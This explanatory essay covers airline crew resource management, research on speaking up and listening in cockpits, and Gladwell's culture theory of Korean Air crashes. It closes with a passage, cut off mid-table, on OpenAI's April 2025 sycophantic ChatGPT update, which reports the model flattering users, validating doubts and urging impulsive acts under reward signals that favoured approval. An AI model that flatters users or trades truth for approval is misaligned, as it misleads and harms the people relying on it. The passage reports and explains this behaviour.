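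Helmreich and his colleagues acknowledge that the first crew resource management courses recommended general strategies without clearly defining what a pilot should do in a cockpit. Delta's later course, typical of the second generation, covered briefings, stress and the chain of errors that leads to an accident. In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and began combining it with technical instruction. By the end of the decade Helmreich's group wanted to present the training as a way of managing error, hoping that even hostile pilots would find it hard to object.

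Regulators moved more slowly. In 1990 the FAA introduced a voluntary scheme that gave airlines more freedom to design their training if all their flight crews took CRM and practised it on full simulated flights. The FAA then made CRM compulsory for US airline pilots from March 1998 and for flight attendants and dispatchers a year later. ICAO's standards also require airlines to train crews in human performance. European regulators expanded their syllabus in 2015 to include resilience and how to handle startle and surprise.

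### Probe, alert, challenge, emergency

Telling junior pilots to be assertive does little to help them choose their words. Graded assertiveness provides a sequence of increasingly direct ways to raise a concern, so that a crew member can start politely and then escalate. The four steps in a common version are probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

United 173 is a good test of the four steps. The table starts at 1750, when the captain wanted another fifteen minutes and about 5,000 lb of fuel remained. It shows how the engineer could have objected at each step, using invented wording.

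| Step | Purpose | The engineer's words | What the captain must do to keep his plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Find out whether the captain has seen the problem | "How much fuel do you want left when we land?" | State a figure |
| Alert | Give the facts and their consequence | "Fifteen minutes burns 3,300 pounds. We'd land with 1,700, and that's under eight minutes." | Dispute the arithmetic or accept the smaller reserve |
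| Challenge | Reject the plan and propose another | "That's not enough, Captain. We need to start the approach now." | Refuse, preferably with a reason |
| Emergency | Demand immediate action | "Captain, turn in now or we'll run out of fuel." | Override an explicit warning |

The full sequence, including the captain's answers, might take a minute and use 220 lb of fuel. The aircraft was about 18 nautical miles from the airport, a little over six minutes at 170 knots. The crew could have argued through every step and still landed with several minutes of fuel left.

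The real engineer's "Not enough" went beyond a probe, but he dropped the objection within seconds. Graded assertiveness matters most at that moment, when the speaker is supposed to take the next step up unless the captain has changed the plan or given a good reason to keep it.

Taking control comes after the last step. A flight engineer had no flight controls, so the engineer at Portland would have needed the first officer's support. The first officer, who was already flying, could have turned towards the airport and asked for clearance to land.

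Under the two-challenge rule, if one pilot fails to respond adequately to two challenges in a row, the other assumes that pilot is incapacitated and takes over. A junior pilot can therefore act without deciding that the captain is incompetent, because a captain who doesn't respond may simply be ill.

The rule's weakness is the word "adequately". If any confident reply counts as adequate, the rule would not have applied to the captain's "Oh, yes" at Tenerife. It would have helped only if the crew had learned to reject an answer that contained neither a change of plan nor a fact they could check.

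Graded assertiveness suits dangers that develop over minutes, such as a fuel shortage. At Tenerife, the engineer's question and the captain's answer alone used up much of the time in which the plane could still have stopped. A crew member who sees a danger that close has to start with the emergency step, and a crew that learned only to begin gently could waste the time it has.

### Phrases with an agreed meaning

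Another tool gives crew members three opening phrases to memorize. The blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017) reproduces a version in which the first officer begins with "Captain, I'm concerned about", moves on to "I'm uncomfortable with", and finally says that the situation is unsafe. Other versions end by calling it a safety issue. If the captain still doesn't respond, the first officer has to take over.

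"I'm concerned about the fuel" ranks as a hint on Fischer and Orasanu's ladder, but it can be more effective than an ordinary hint because both pilots have learned that it is the first of three warnings. An improvised remark could mean anything from mild curiosity to alarm, depending on who makes it, while an agreed phrase means much the same from a frank first officer as from a deferential one. "Mayday" works in the same way, and Avianca 52's crew lost that benefit when they said "priority" instead.

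The phrases keep their meaning only if crews use them sparingly. If first officers say they are "concerned" about minor problems such as a late meal cart, captains will stop listening for the word. The phrases also don't include a deadline or an action, so the speaker has to add them, as in "I'm uncomfortable with another fifteen minutes. We need to start the approach now."

### What captains had to learn

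A junior pilot can complete every step and still fail if the captain treats each one as an irritation. CRM therefore also teaches captains to invite corrections before the flight, when nobody has yet made a mistake, and to ask for information during it. They should answer a challenge by acting on it, checking it or explaining why they disagree.

*Speaking Up?* quotes *Beyond the Checklist*, by Suzanne Gordon, Patrick Mendenhall and Bonnie Blair O'Connor, on how instructors tried to change the image of a good captain. The instructors said a captain who demands to hear about mistakes has "secure authority", and one who tries to do everything alone has "insecure authority". The labels were shrewd because, although some domineering captains were never going to change, their first officers could learn to see the behaviour as a weakness instead of a sign of command.

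An invitation to speak up is most useful when it is specific. "Speak up if you see anything" is easy for a captain to say, and a first officer can't tell whether the captain means it. If the captain says "Tell me when we reach four thousand pounds, whatever else I'm doing," a first officer who later interrupts is carrying out an order. In Brown and Levinson's formula, this reduces the imposition, R, to almost nothing.

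### What evaluators could measure

Evaluations of training commonly use Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: what trainees thought of the course, what they learned, whether they behaved differently at work, and what changed for the organisation, which for an airline means safety. Results at each successive level matter more but are harder to obtain. A questionnaire at the end of the course can measure the first level.

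*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction. A second review led by Salas, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees again liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, both across and within industries. Neither review could establish whether the training had improved safety.

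In a 2008 meta-analysis, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 evaluations. They found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

| Review | Accounts covered | Reactions | Learning and attitudes | Behaviour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues, 2001 | 58, in aviation | Positive | Improved | Improved | Undetermined |
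| *Does crew resource management training work?*, 2006 | 28, in five industries | Positive | Mixed | Mixed | Undetermined |
| O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | 16 | Positive | Large effect on attitudes, medium on knowledge | Large effect | No combined estimate |

Researchers calculate the size of an effect by dividing the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 puts the average trained pilot above about 79% of untrained pilots, compared with about 69% for an effect of 0.5.

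These figures are impressive for a short course, but they depend on what the evaluators measured. People who have just spent two days hearing that juniors should question captains will score better on a questionnaire about whether juniors should. Published evaluations may also overstate the training's effect, since an airline has little reason to publicise a course that failed. A large average effect can fit with the mixed results of 2006, because some programmes may work well and others hardly at all.

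### Attitudes that improved and then slipped

The attitude surveys give one of the better reasons to think the courses themselves changed people's minds. Helmreich and colleagues show results from two major US airlines for attitudes to command, communication and the effects of stress. Neither airline had emphasised stress in its courses, and the stress scores stayed fairly flat. If pilots had simply learned to give modern-sounding answers, those scores should probably have risen too.

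Some of the gains did not last. When the researchers surveyed pilots in several organisations some years after their first course, acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even where the airline provided refresher training. Helmreich and his co-authors could only guess why. Managers may not have supported the training, and the senior pilots who assess others may not have insisted on it. Courses broadened to suit every group of employees may have become too vague.

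They also suspected that crews had forgotten what CRM was for. When they asked crews what it was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better", with no mention of catching errors. A first officer who thinks CRM means getting along might reasonably conclude that sharply challenging the captain is bad CRM.

A small group of pilots rejected the training altogether, and remedial courses did little to change that. Helmreich and colleagues found such pilots, whose nicknames included "cowboys" and "drongos", in every airline, and any chief pilot could name them.

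Average survey scores hide how much damage a captain who despises questions can do. A first officer most needs a challenge sequence with that kind of captain. If the training improves only captains who already welcome questions, the average will rise while the most dangerous cockpits stay the same.

Behaviour is harder to fake than attitudes, but crews in a simulator test know that an assessor is looking for teamwork and can put it on for the test. Helmreich and his colleagues preferred line audits, in which observers sit in on ordinary flights and nobody's licence is at stake. These audits found that CRM changed behaviour when it included simulated flights and regular refreshers, but that a significant percentage of pilots ignored what they had learned about using automation, such as to switch to manual flying when there was no time to reprogram the computer. Crews may still behave better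 with an observer in the cockpit, so audits may also overstate everyday performance.

### The state of the training in 2026

In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) looked back over the decades since Helmreich's influential 1993 paper and found that earlier calls for more rigorous evaluation had apparently produced few recent studies. For evidence of effectiveness, they still rely on two older reviews, neither of which could determine CRM's effect on safety.

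They describe an industry in which CRM has sometimes become a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides or e-learning that a pilot completes alone. A pilot training alone can't practise interrupting another person. Pilots often write the courses without help from anyone trained in teaching or psychology. Regulators add topics to the syllabus after accidents but give little guidance on what to teach about each one. Small airlines can hire outside trainers whom the regulator doesn't oversee directly.

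Pollitt and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and they write partly from their own experience as captains, trainers and researchers. Their paper is therefore more useful as an informed account of how airlines teach CRM than as an estimate of how well it works. It does suggest caution about the older results, because an evaluation of a two-day seminar with simulator practice is weak evidence of how well a video that a pilot watches at home works.

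### Why falling accident rates don't settle the matter

Airline flying has become much safer since 1981, but Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) argued that accident rates could not show whether CRM training worked, because accidents were so rare and programmes so varied.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. An airline makes 500,000 flights a year, with an average of one accident per million flights, so it can expect five accidents in ten years. Suppose it introduces training that has no effect whatever. If accidents occur independently, the chance of two or fewer in the next ten years is

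e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2) ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. The airline would probably announce a success. Now suppose that the training really halves the risk, so that the airline can expect 2.5 accidents. The chance of five or more is still about 11%, and in that case an excellent course would look useless.

Researchers would need roughly 45 million flights by trained crews and another 45 million by untrained crews to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk, by the usual statistical standard. If each group flew 500,000 flights a year, this would take 90 years.

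Combining many airlines would provide enough flights, but those flights would differ in more than CRM training. During the same decades, airlines acquired better warnings of terrain and other aircraft, more reliable engines and better simulators. Newer airliners also had no flight engineer, leaving one fewer person who might give a warning. Large American airlines adopted CRM early, and they could also afford new aircraft. Regulators eventually made the training compulsory, so researchers no longer have a comparable group of airlines without it.

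Reports of smaller incidents are far more numerous, but their number is hard to interpret. When American Airlines let pilots report errors without fear of punishment, it received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. A rise in such reports could mean that pilots are making more errors or that they are being more honest about them, and good training should make them more honest.

### United 232

Advocates of CRM most often cite United 232. On 19 July 1989 an engine of the DC-10 failed catastrophically over Iowa and destroyed the hydraulic systems, which left the aircraft almost uncontrollable. No airline had trained its pilots for such an emergency. Another United captain, who was travelling as a passenger, came forward to help, and he and the three crew members crash-landed the aircraft at Sioux City. More than 100 people died, but almost 200 survived.

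The captain, Al Haynes, credited CRM in talks for years afterwards. His view deserves some weight because he had flown under both the old customs and the new, and United had been teaching CRM for eight years. But we can't tell from a single flight what an untrained crew would have done. Four experienced pilots might have cooperated anyway when their lives depended on it.

United 232 is also a poor test of speaking up. Everyone in the cockpit knew at once that they were in serious trouble, so nobody had to persuade a confident captain of the danger. Goguen and colleagues had found that crews already spoke more directly in a recognised emergency. The flight is better evidence for the other part of the training, which teaches a captain to use everybody's knowledge and share the work.

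### A trained first officer who still hinted

First Air Flight 6560 was more like the accidents that had prompted the training. On 20 August 2011 the Boeing 737 was approaching Resolute Bay in northern Canada when it drifted to the right of its course. The first officer noticed and told the captain, but the approach continued. The first officer later said, "3 mile and not configured", meaning they were three miles out and the aircraft was not yet set up for landing. The crew began to climb away only after an automatic warning, too late to avoid a hill near the runway. The crash killed 12 of the 15 people aboard.

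Company policy required crews to abandon an unstable approach, so the first officer's remark gave a reason to climb away, but he left the captain to draw that conclusion. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the captain didn't understand the remark as guidance to go around and kept preparing to land. On Fischer and Orasanu's ladder, the remark was a hint, and it failed much as the fuel figures at Portland had 33 years earlier.

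Both men had taken CRM training. The Board concluded that the training had not given them enough practical strategies for communicating, solving problems and managing their workload. The Board also judged that the first officer was too busy to work out how to change the captain's mind.

This finding supports teaching pilots prepared phrases over generally encouraging them to speak up. A pilot with no attention to spare can't compose a tactful and effective challenge, but might manage to say "Go around" after rehearsing it often enough. The accident is therefore weaker evidence against CRM as a whole than against CRM training that taught principles without enough practice.

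### Why trained crews stay silent

Accidents reveal only the cases where staying silent ended badly. For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about times they could have spoken up about safety. Although CRM had been normal for decades, they reported staying silent half the time on average.

The next table gives the results by role, using figures that *Speaking Up?* reproduces. The purser is the senior flight attendant. Participants rated how often they had spoken up, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and could give more than one reason for staying silent on an occasion they remembered.

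| Role | Participants | Average rating | Most common reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captains | 261 | 87 | Damaging a relationship (53%), harm or embarrassment to others (24%) |
| First officers | 334 | 31 | Damaging a relationship (43%), futility (33%), getting a bad label (29%) |
| Pursers | 307 | 28 | Conflict between safety and efficiency (70%), punishment (67%), time pressure (41%) |
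| Flight attendants | 849 | 58 | Punishment (81%), futility (51%), damaging a relationship (42%) |

The first officers' rating is surprising, since their job includes catching the captain's mistakes. Only 11% mentioned the difference in status as a reason for not speaking up, and 23% feared punishment. Many more worried about damaging the relationship with someone they had to sit beside for hours, and captains gave that reason even more often. If these answers are accurate, rank is only part of the problem. A captain who insists on being called by first name may reduce the fear of authority but also make the first officer reluctant to spoil a friendly atmosphere.

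A third of the first officers thought that speaking up would be futile. Assertiveness training can't do much to change that belief, which may be correct. Only captains can disprove it, by visibly changing a plan when someone objects.

Several features of the study limit what it can show about CRM. Participants rated their own behaviour from memory, and people may remember routine corrections less well than the times they kept quiet about something that later mattered. The captains' score is hard to compare with the others because Bienefeld and Grote define speaking up as a challenge from lower to higher status, and a captain has no superior in the cockpit. The study also had no comparison group of untrained crews, so first officers at this airline might have been even quieter without the training.

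*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems*, a later study, analysed survey answers from 1,490 aircrew at a European airline to study psychological safety, the belief that colleagues won't punish or humiliate you for taking a risk such as admitting a mistake. People of higher status felt safer and spoke up more, and so did people who thought their leader welcomed contributions. The statistical pattern is consistent with the idea that status and leadership affect whether people speak up by changing how safe they feel. But a survey can't rule out the reverse, that people start to feel safe after they speak up and come to no harm.

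Pursers carry messages between the cabin and the cockpit, and whether they spoke up to the pilots was related to how safe they felt among their own cabin crew. How safe they felt with the pilots and how welcoming the captain seemed showed no effect. A captain's friendly briefing may therefore do less to encourage pursers to speak up than their own colleagues can.

Pollitt and colleagues cite more recent research by Perkins and others, which found that many first officers still hesitated to speak up when the cockpit lacked psychological safety. Perkins's group blame CRM for telling captains to encourage their crews without giving the captains adequate tools to do so.

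Uncertainty about the danger itself is not among the common reasons for silence in Bienefeld and Grote's table, though 13% of first officers mentioned inexperience in their job or aircraft. Self-doubt may matter more for cabin crew. Chute and Wiener (1996), in *Cockpit/Cabin Communication*, found that flight attendants hesitated to take safety information to the pilots partly because they doubted that it was accurate or important. They may not know whether a noise is normal or whether the pilots have already seen a warning light. Attendants need a way to report what they notice without diagnosing it, and pilots who will check it.

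Pilots don't always take warnings from cabin crew seriously. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an incident in which badly packed chemicals reacted in an airliner's cargo compartment and filled the cabin with light smoke and irritating fumes. A flight attendant repeatedly told the first officer that conditions were getting worse, but neither pilot took the reports seriously. On the final approach, the heat softened part of the cabin floor until it began to sink, and passengers had to leave their row. The captain only started to say that the problem might be more than fumes when an off-duty first officer, travelling as a passenger, confirmed what the attendant had seen.

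## What 172 accident recordings show about speaking up, listening and national culture

Unlike surveys such as Bienefeld and Grote's, cockpit recordings don't depend on what aircrew remember. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts from 172 accidents. They measured safety voice (speaking up about a perceived hazard) separately from safety listening (how others respond). Crews had nearly always spoken up, and the researchers concluded that speaking up isn't enough to prevent accidents.

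### How the researchers counted warnings

The researchers found 372 transcripts in three online databases. After they excluded duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve and transcripts in other languages, 172 remained. These came from accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people in total. The researchers analysed 14,128 turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers, where a turn is everything one person says before somebody else speaks.

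Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a potentially dangerous situation or expressed concern. Routine checklist items didn't count. The assistants then read the next three turns and scored the response as −1 if others disagreed, 0 if they ignored the concern, 1 if they agreed and 2 if they acted at once. Each flight's listening score is the average of these scores.

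| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accidents in which the crew raised a hazard | All but two |
| Share of the crew's turns that raised one | 14% on average |
| Average listening score | 0.89, just below spoken agreement |
| Accidents with only good listening | 82 |
| Accidents with repeated poor listening | 33 |

One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed in flight, so its crew may have had no hazard to report.

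The researchers also found that first officers and flight engineers were listened to less well than captains, but they don't give the two average scores. They report a p-value of 0.002, but the test statistic beside it (*F* = 1.345, with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.25, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. The data are public, as *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) explains, so anyone could recalculate the result.

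Crews spoke up less on flights with poor listening, though listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Noort and colleagues think a bad response discourages the next warning. But this test compared whole flights, not what people said before and after each response, so it can't show which came first. The printed coefficient is also negative, which would mean that crews spoke up less when listening was better, if the listening scale ran as described. The researchers may have reversed the scale for this test.

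### Does it follow that speaking up is not enough?

The finding that crews spoke up is less surprising than it sounds, because the study counted any mention of a hazard, however soft or late. One of its examples of safety voice comes from United 173. The first officer said, "We can't make anything," and the captain told him to declare a mayday, which the assistants scored as immediate action. By then the engines were failing. In another example, the co-pilot of a US Air Force plane remarked, "lot of birds here," and the captain agreed. They had no time to avoid the birds, and 24 people died.

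Tenerife, United 173 and Avianca 52 are all in the collection. The usual claim about these accidents is that somebody spoke up, but too softly. The study can't test that claim because it counts a hint like "lot of birds here" the same as a plain warning like "Stop!" The researchers call hints "muted" safety voice and examined them in a separate experiment, *The sounds of safety silence* (2021). They suggest that others use the recordings to study how assertive the warnings were.

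The collection also leaves out flights that a warning saved. The next table, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters.

| | Someone mentions the hazard | Nobody mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in danger | 9,990 | 10 |
| Crashes | 100 | 1 |
| Risk of crashing | 1% | 10% |

Here silence makes a crash ten times as likely, yet crews spoke up in 100 of the 101 accidents. Someone who read only the accident transcripts would see almost the same pattern that Noort and colleagues saw, and might wrongly conclude that speaking up hardly helps.

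The same caution applies to listening. In 82 accidents, every scored response was favourable. Some of those crews had a problem that no conversation could solve. On SAS 751, for example, the first officer reported the engine trouble several times and the others understood, but the engines had already taken in ice from the wings.

The coding itself is shaky. The researchers checked agreement between coders on two transcripts, with 291 turns, and reported a score of 0.62 on a measure called Gwet's AC1:

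AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With two categories, chance agreement under this formula is at most 0.5, so a score of 0.62 means the coders agreed on at most 81% of turns. They disagreed on at least 19%, which is more than the average share of turns that counted as safety voice. This disagreement makes comparisons between flights less reliable, but it hardly affects the finding that almost every crew said something, because one clear remark is enough for a flight to count. The researchers report no agreement check for listening.

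What survives is a narrower conclusion, but still a useful one. An investigator can't assume that nobody spoke up just because an aircraft crashed.

### Better listening and less voice after 1981

Noort and colleagues expected CRM to have increased both voice (speaking up about hazards) and listening. They took 1981 as its starting date, although many airlines adopted it later. In accidents after that date, crews listened better but spent less of their conversation raising hazards. Both changes appeared mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less inclined to accept unequal authority as normal. In their conclusion, they write that voice "improved", which contradicts their results.

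The researchers offer two explanations for the decline in speaking up. A crew member whose captain listens the first time doesn't need to repeat the warning. And if training helped crews deal with hazards, some flights with plenty of good warnings would have landed safely and so would not appear in a set of accident recordings.

Longer recordings could also have lowered the measured rate of safety voice, because it is calculated as a share of all the crew's turns. Recorders from the early 2000s onwards typically keep 120 minutes of sound, four times as much as older ones. Suppose a crew mentions a hazard in 10 of its 70 turns during the last half hour, a share of 14%. Including 210 turns from the uneventful hour and a half before would cut the share to under 4%, although the crew gave the same warnings. Longer recordings can't explain a decline before the recorders changed, but the test of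 the trend used year as its only predictor, so it can't separate the effect of recording length from that of CRM.

The improvement in listening needs checking too, because the researchers give a p-value below 0.001, but the printed test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20. Even if the improvement is real, comparing accidents from before and after a particular year can't show that training caused it.

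### How a listener can go wrong

If a captain disagrees with a warning, Noort and colleagues count it as the worst kind of listening. That seems wrong when the warning is mistaken. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, therefore asked whether listeners engaged with what they heard. They studied 45 incidents, including some from the 172 accidents and some near misses, and sorted the responses into six types:

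| Type | What the listener does | Engages with the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Acts on it | Yes |
| Declining | Rejects it after considering it | Yes |
| Questioning | Asks what the speaker said or meant | Yes |
| Elaborating | Adds information or works out what to do | Yes |
| Dismissing | Brushes it aside or ignores it | No |
| Token listening | Agrees, but doesn't act accordingly | No |

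The examples show several ways a soft warning can still succeed. In 1992 a cargo aircraft, Trans-Air Service 671, lost engines over France. The first officer asked about a military airfield, "Can we land there?" The captain said the runway was too short. Instead of arguing, the first officer asked the controller how long it was. The answer was 4,000 metres, and the captain changed his mind. The first officer only asked questions, but the second question produced a fact the captain could hardly dispute.

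In 2017 Air Canada 759 was about to land at San Francisco on a taxiway where other airliners were waiting. The crew told the controller they could see lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they were cleared to land. He confirmed it and correctly said the runway was empty, but he missed the hint that they might be heading for the wrong place. A pilot on the taxiway then said over the radio, "He's on the taxiway!" and the controller ordered Air Canada to abort the landing. Pandolfo and colleagues call this "amplifying", which means that a third party repeats a concern, usually more plainly.

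A third party can also refuse to cooperate. In 1999 the crew of United 1448 got lost in fog and stopped on an active runway. They told the controller where they thought they were, but she told them not to talk and cleared US Air 2998 to take off. That crew said they would stay off all runways until somebody had worked out what was going on. The take-off couldn't happen without them, so they didn't have to convince her that she was wrong.

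The six types can be hard to apply. The researchers count the KLM captain's "What do you say?" at Tenerife as questioning, which is a form of engagement. The question got the flight engineer to repeat himself, but the captain then replied with a baseless "Oh, yes". A listener may also seem to ignore a warning he never heard. One pilot who didn't answer repeated warnings about restricted airspace was on another frequency.

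The near misses only partly make up for the lack of recordings from flights that landed safely. Most come from air traffic control recordings, because cockpit recorders usually record over a near miss before anyone saves it. Air traffic control recordings don't include what the first officer told the captain, which is the warning of most interest here.

In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie turned the six types into a coding manual and tested it much more thoroughly than Noort's team had tested theirs. Three coders applied it to 110 new transcripts with an agreement score (AC1) of 0.87, though they were less consistent about the rarer types, including dismissing and token listening. The manual still treats safety voice as either present or absent, so it doesn't measure directness.

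The doctoral thesis *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) then applied the manual to 412 incidents. Listening helped crews and controllers recover an accurate picture of their situation, and incidents in which they did so were less severe. This is the best evidence so far that listening matters to the outcome. Some of the link between listening and severity may arise because slowly developing problems leave more time to listen and are also easier to survive.

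### What national culture predicted

Noort and colleagues measured power distance with an index by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries from roughly 0 to 100. They gave each crew the score of the country where its airline was registered. The scores of the 42 countries ranged from 11 to 104.

Power distance alone did not predict whether a turn contained safety voice, but it affected who spoke up. For first officers and flight engineers, each extra point multiplied the odds by 0.992. Over 50 points, that gives

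0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67

which is the same as saying that their odds were about 1.5 times lower. If juniors in one country raised a hazard in 14% of their turns, juniors in a country 50 points higher would do so in about 10%. For captains the odds went the other way, rising by about a third over 50 points. In more hierarchical countries, captains seem to have done more of the warning themselves.

The evidence for these two effects is not strong (p = 0.034 and p = 0.036). According to Pandolfo and colleagues, over half of the transcripts involved American aircraft or airspace. That leaves only a few flights on average for each of the other countries, so a couple of unusual crews could make a country look deferential.

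The researchers also fitted a curve to the share of all crew turns that raised a hazard. It reaches about 18% at an index score of 33, falls to 11% at 68 and then climbs to 38% at 100. The last part of the curve is unreliable because few airlines come from countries near the top of the index. Overall, though, the results don't support a simple rule that hierarchy stops crews from speaking up.

Power distance didn't predict worse listening to juniors; the correlation was practically zero (−0.04). This counts against the common idea that captains from hierarchical countries dismiss their first officers. Noort and colleagues suggest that speaking up is a more extreme act in such countries, so captains take more notice. Another possibility is that juniors there wait until the danger is obvious to everyone.

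Investigators were more likely to blame poor crew interaction for an accident when the airline came from a country with high power distance. The odds were about 1.8 times higher for every 20-point increase in power distance. This fits the familiar picture better than the other results do. Either crews in those countries worked together less well, or investigators who expected deference were quicker to find it.

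The index is a crude measure of culture in a cockpit. Critics of Hofstede object that a national average hides the differences between people within a country. Many pilots fly for foreign airlines, so the airline's country may not be their own, and the study applied scores from 2015 to accidents as far back as 1962. Noort and colleagues argue that such errors would hide part of the true effect, which is right if the errors are random. But hierarchical countries also tend to be poorer, which can affect training and equipment, so some of the apparent effect of culture may be due to differences in wealth. Fischer and Orasanu also found an unexpectedly narrow gap between the ranks among European pilots, which is another reason for doubt.

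### Malcolm Gladwell and Korean Air

Gladwell makes the best-known argument about culture in the cockpit in "The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes", a chapter of *Outliers*. Korean Air had a terrible safety record until the late 1990s, which he attributes largely to deference. In an interview quoted in Eugene Wei's *Asiana Flight 214*, he argues that modern airliners need two pilots who treat each other as equals, which is difficult in a country with high power distance. He adds that Korean Air fixed the problem once it recognised that it was cultural. According to Contrarian's *Malcolm Gladwell, Oriental deference, and the Asiana crash*, he also told CNN that the pilot's culture is the "single most important variable" in whether a plane crashes.

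His main example is Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 that hit a hill on the approach to Guam on 6 August 1997, killing 229 of the 254 people aboard. According to Business Insider's summary of his account, the first officer and flight engineer saw a problem early but mentioned it too indirectly for the tired captain to notice. The first officer didn't speak directly until about six seconds before the crash, and didn't take control.

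Gladwell relies on the cockpit transcript in the NTSB's accident report, particularly on the first officer's remark: "Don't you think it rains more? In this area, here?" Gladwell reads this as a veiled warning about the weather.

After an Asiana airliner crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, commentators revived the theory. The Korean (2013), who blogs under that pseudonym at *Ask a Korean!*, replied with a long critique. The most damaging objection concerns that remark. The New Inquiry's *according to Gladwell's own logic, why should we believe anything Gladwell says?* reproduces the lines that Gladwell left out just before it. The captain had been planning to request a 20-mile deviation to the left during the descent, the first officer had agreed, and somebody had chuckled. The captain was already discussing how to avoid the weather, so the remark sounds much more like part of that conversation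 than a junior's carefully prepared hint.

*Gladwell's Culture &amp; Air Crashes Analysis Badly Flawed*, by Koreantoast, summarises another objection, that three of the seven fatal Korean Air accidents Gladwell counted were military attacks or terrorism. Soviet fighters shot at two of the airliners, and the third was bombed. Plainer speech in the cockpit would not have prevented the bombing. Removing these cases weakens the statistics, but the rest of the airline's record was still bad enough for South Korea's president to call it an embarrassment in 1999.

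In his reply, reposted as *Malcolm Gladwell's Reponse To The Culturalism Post* (2018), Gladwell praised the blog's discussion of "culturalism", the habit of explaining too much by culture, and said he had stressed culture because people can change it. That answers the charge of fatalism, but it doesn't defend the shortened transcript. In a follow-up, The Korean (2013) didn't rule out cultural explanations, but asked that anyone offering one know the culture well and examine how it worked in the particular situation.

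The Guam accident gives Gladwell some support even without the remark about rain. The NTSB blamed the captain for briefing and handling the approach poorly, and the other two men for failing to monitor and cross-check him effectively. Deference could explain their failure, but so could inattention or the airline's inadequate training, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor. This crew would count as having spoken up under Noort's rules, because the first officer called for a missed approach in the last seconds.

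The 1999 crash of a Korean Air cargo flight near London's Stansted Airport fits the theory better, but not completely. The captain had two subordinates from the same country, and one of them did speak up plainly. The captain's attitude display, which shows how far an aircraft is tilted, had failed, and he rolled the 747 into a steep bank after take-off. The first officer, whose own display was working, said nothing. The flight engineer called out "Bank" several times, but the captain didn't correct the turn.

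Noort's results allow a rough estimate of how much national culture might matter. South Korea scores 60 on Hofstede's index and the United States 40. That 20-point difference would multiply the juniors' odds of raising a hazard by 0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.85. If American juniors raised a hazard in 14% of their turns, Korean juniors would do so in about 12%. This difference is far too small to make national culture the most important variable in a crash. It also weakens Gladwell's account of Korean Air's recovery, because the airline overhauled its pilot training and English requirements as well as its cockpit habits.

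Asiana 214 is weak evidence for Gladwell's view. Its crew raised hazards in only 1.1% of their turns, the lowest share in the collection among flights where anybody spoke up, but the recording ran for about two hours, most of it before the crew was in any danger.

None of these figures directly tests Gladwell's claim that junior Korean crew members hint when others would speak plainly. To test it, researchers would have to score how direct each warning was in the original language, because Korean verb endings mark how much deference a speaker is showing and English translations usually lose them.

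## OpenAI, April 2025: testers' unease and a sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that had felt wrong to some of its own testers. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had begun flattering people absurdly. Much like a first officer with a doubtful warning, the testers had an impression but no measurement to support it, while the company's tests and user trials looked good. There is no recording of what they said, so the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account and from employees who later talked to journalists.

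### Agreement at the user's expense

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users or flatters them at the expense of the truth or their interests. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of a model that accepts "18 - 12 = 5" because the user has said so. A model might also get the sum wrong because it is bad at arithmetic, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) counts only errors that appear when the user has signalled a false belief. Testers can therefore check for this kind of sycophancy by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion.

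Flattery is harder to test for when there is no right answer. One user mockingly asked the April version whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later admitted that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, all of which a reply can do without stating anything false.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, already discouraged this behaviour. Fortune quotes it as saying that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

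### How approval can outweigh honesty

The fullest official explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, among other things, and the model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

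The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a new way of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the model could give the would-be café owner either of two replies:

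| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal |
|---|---|---|
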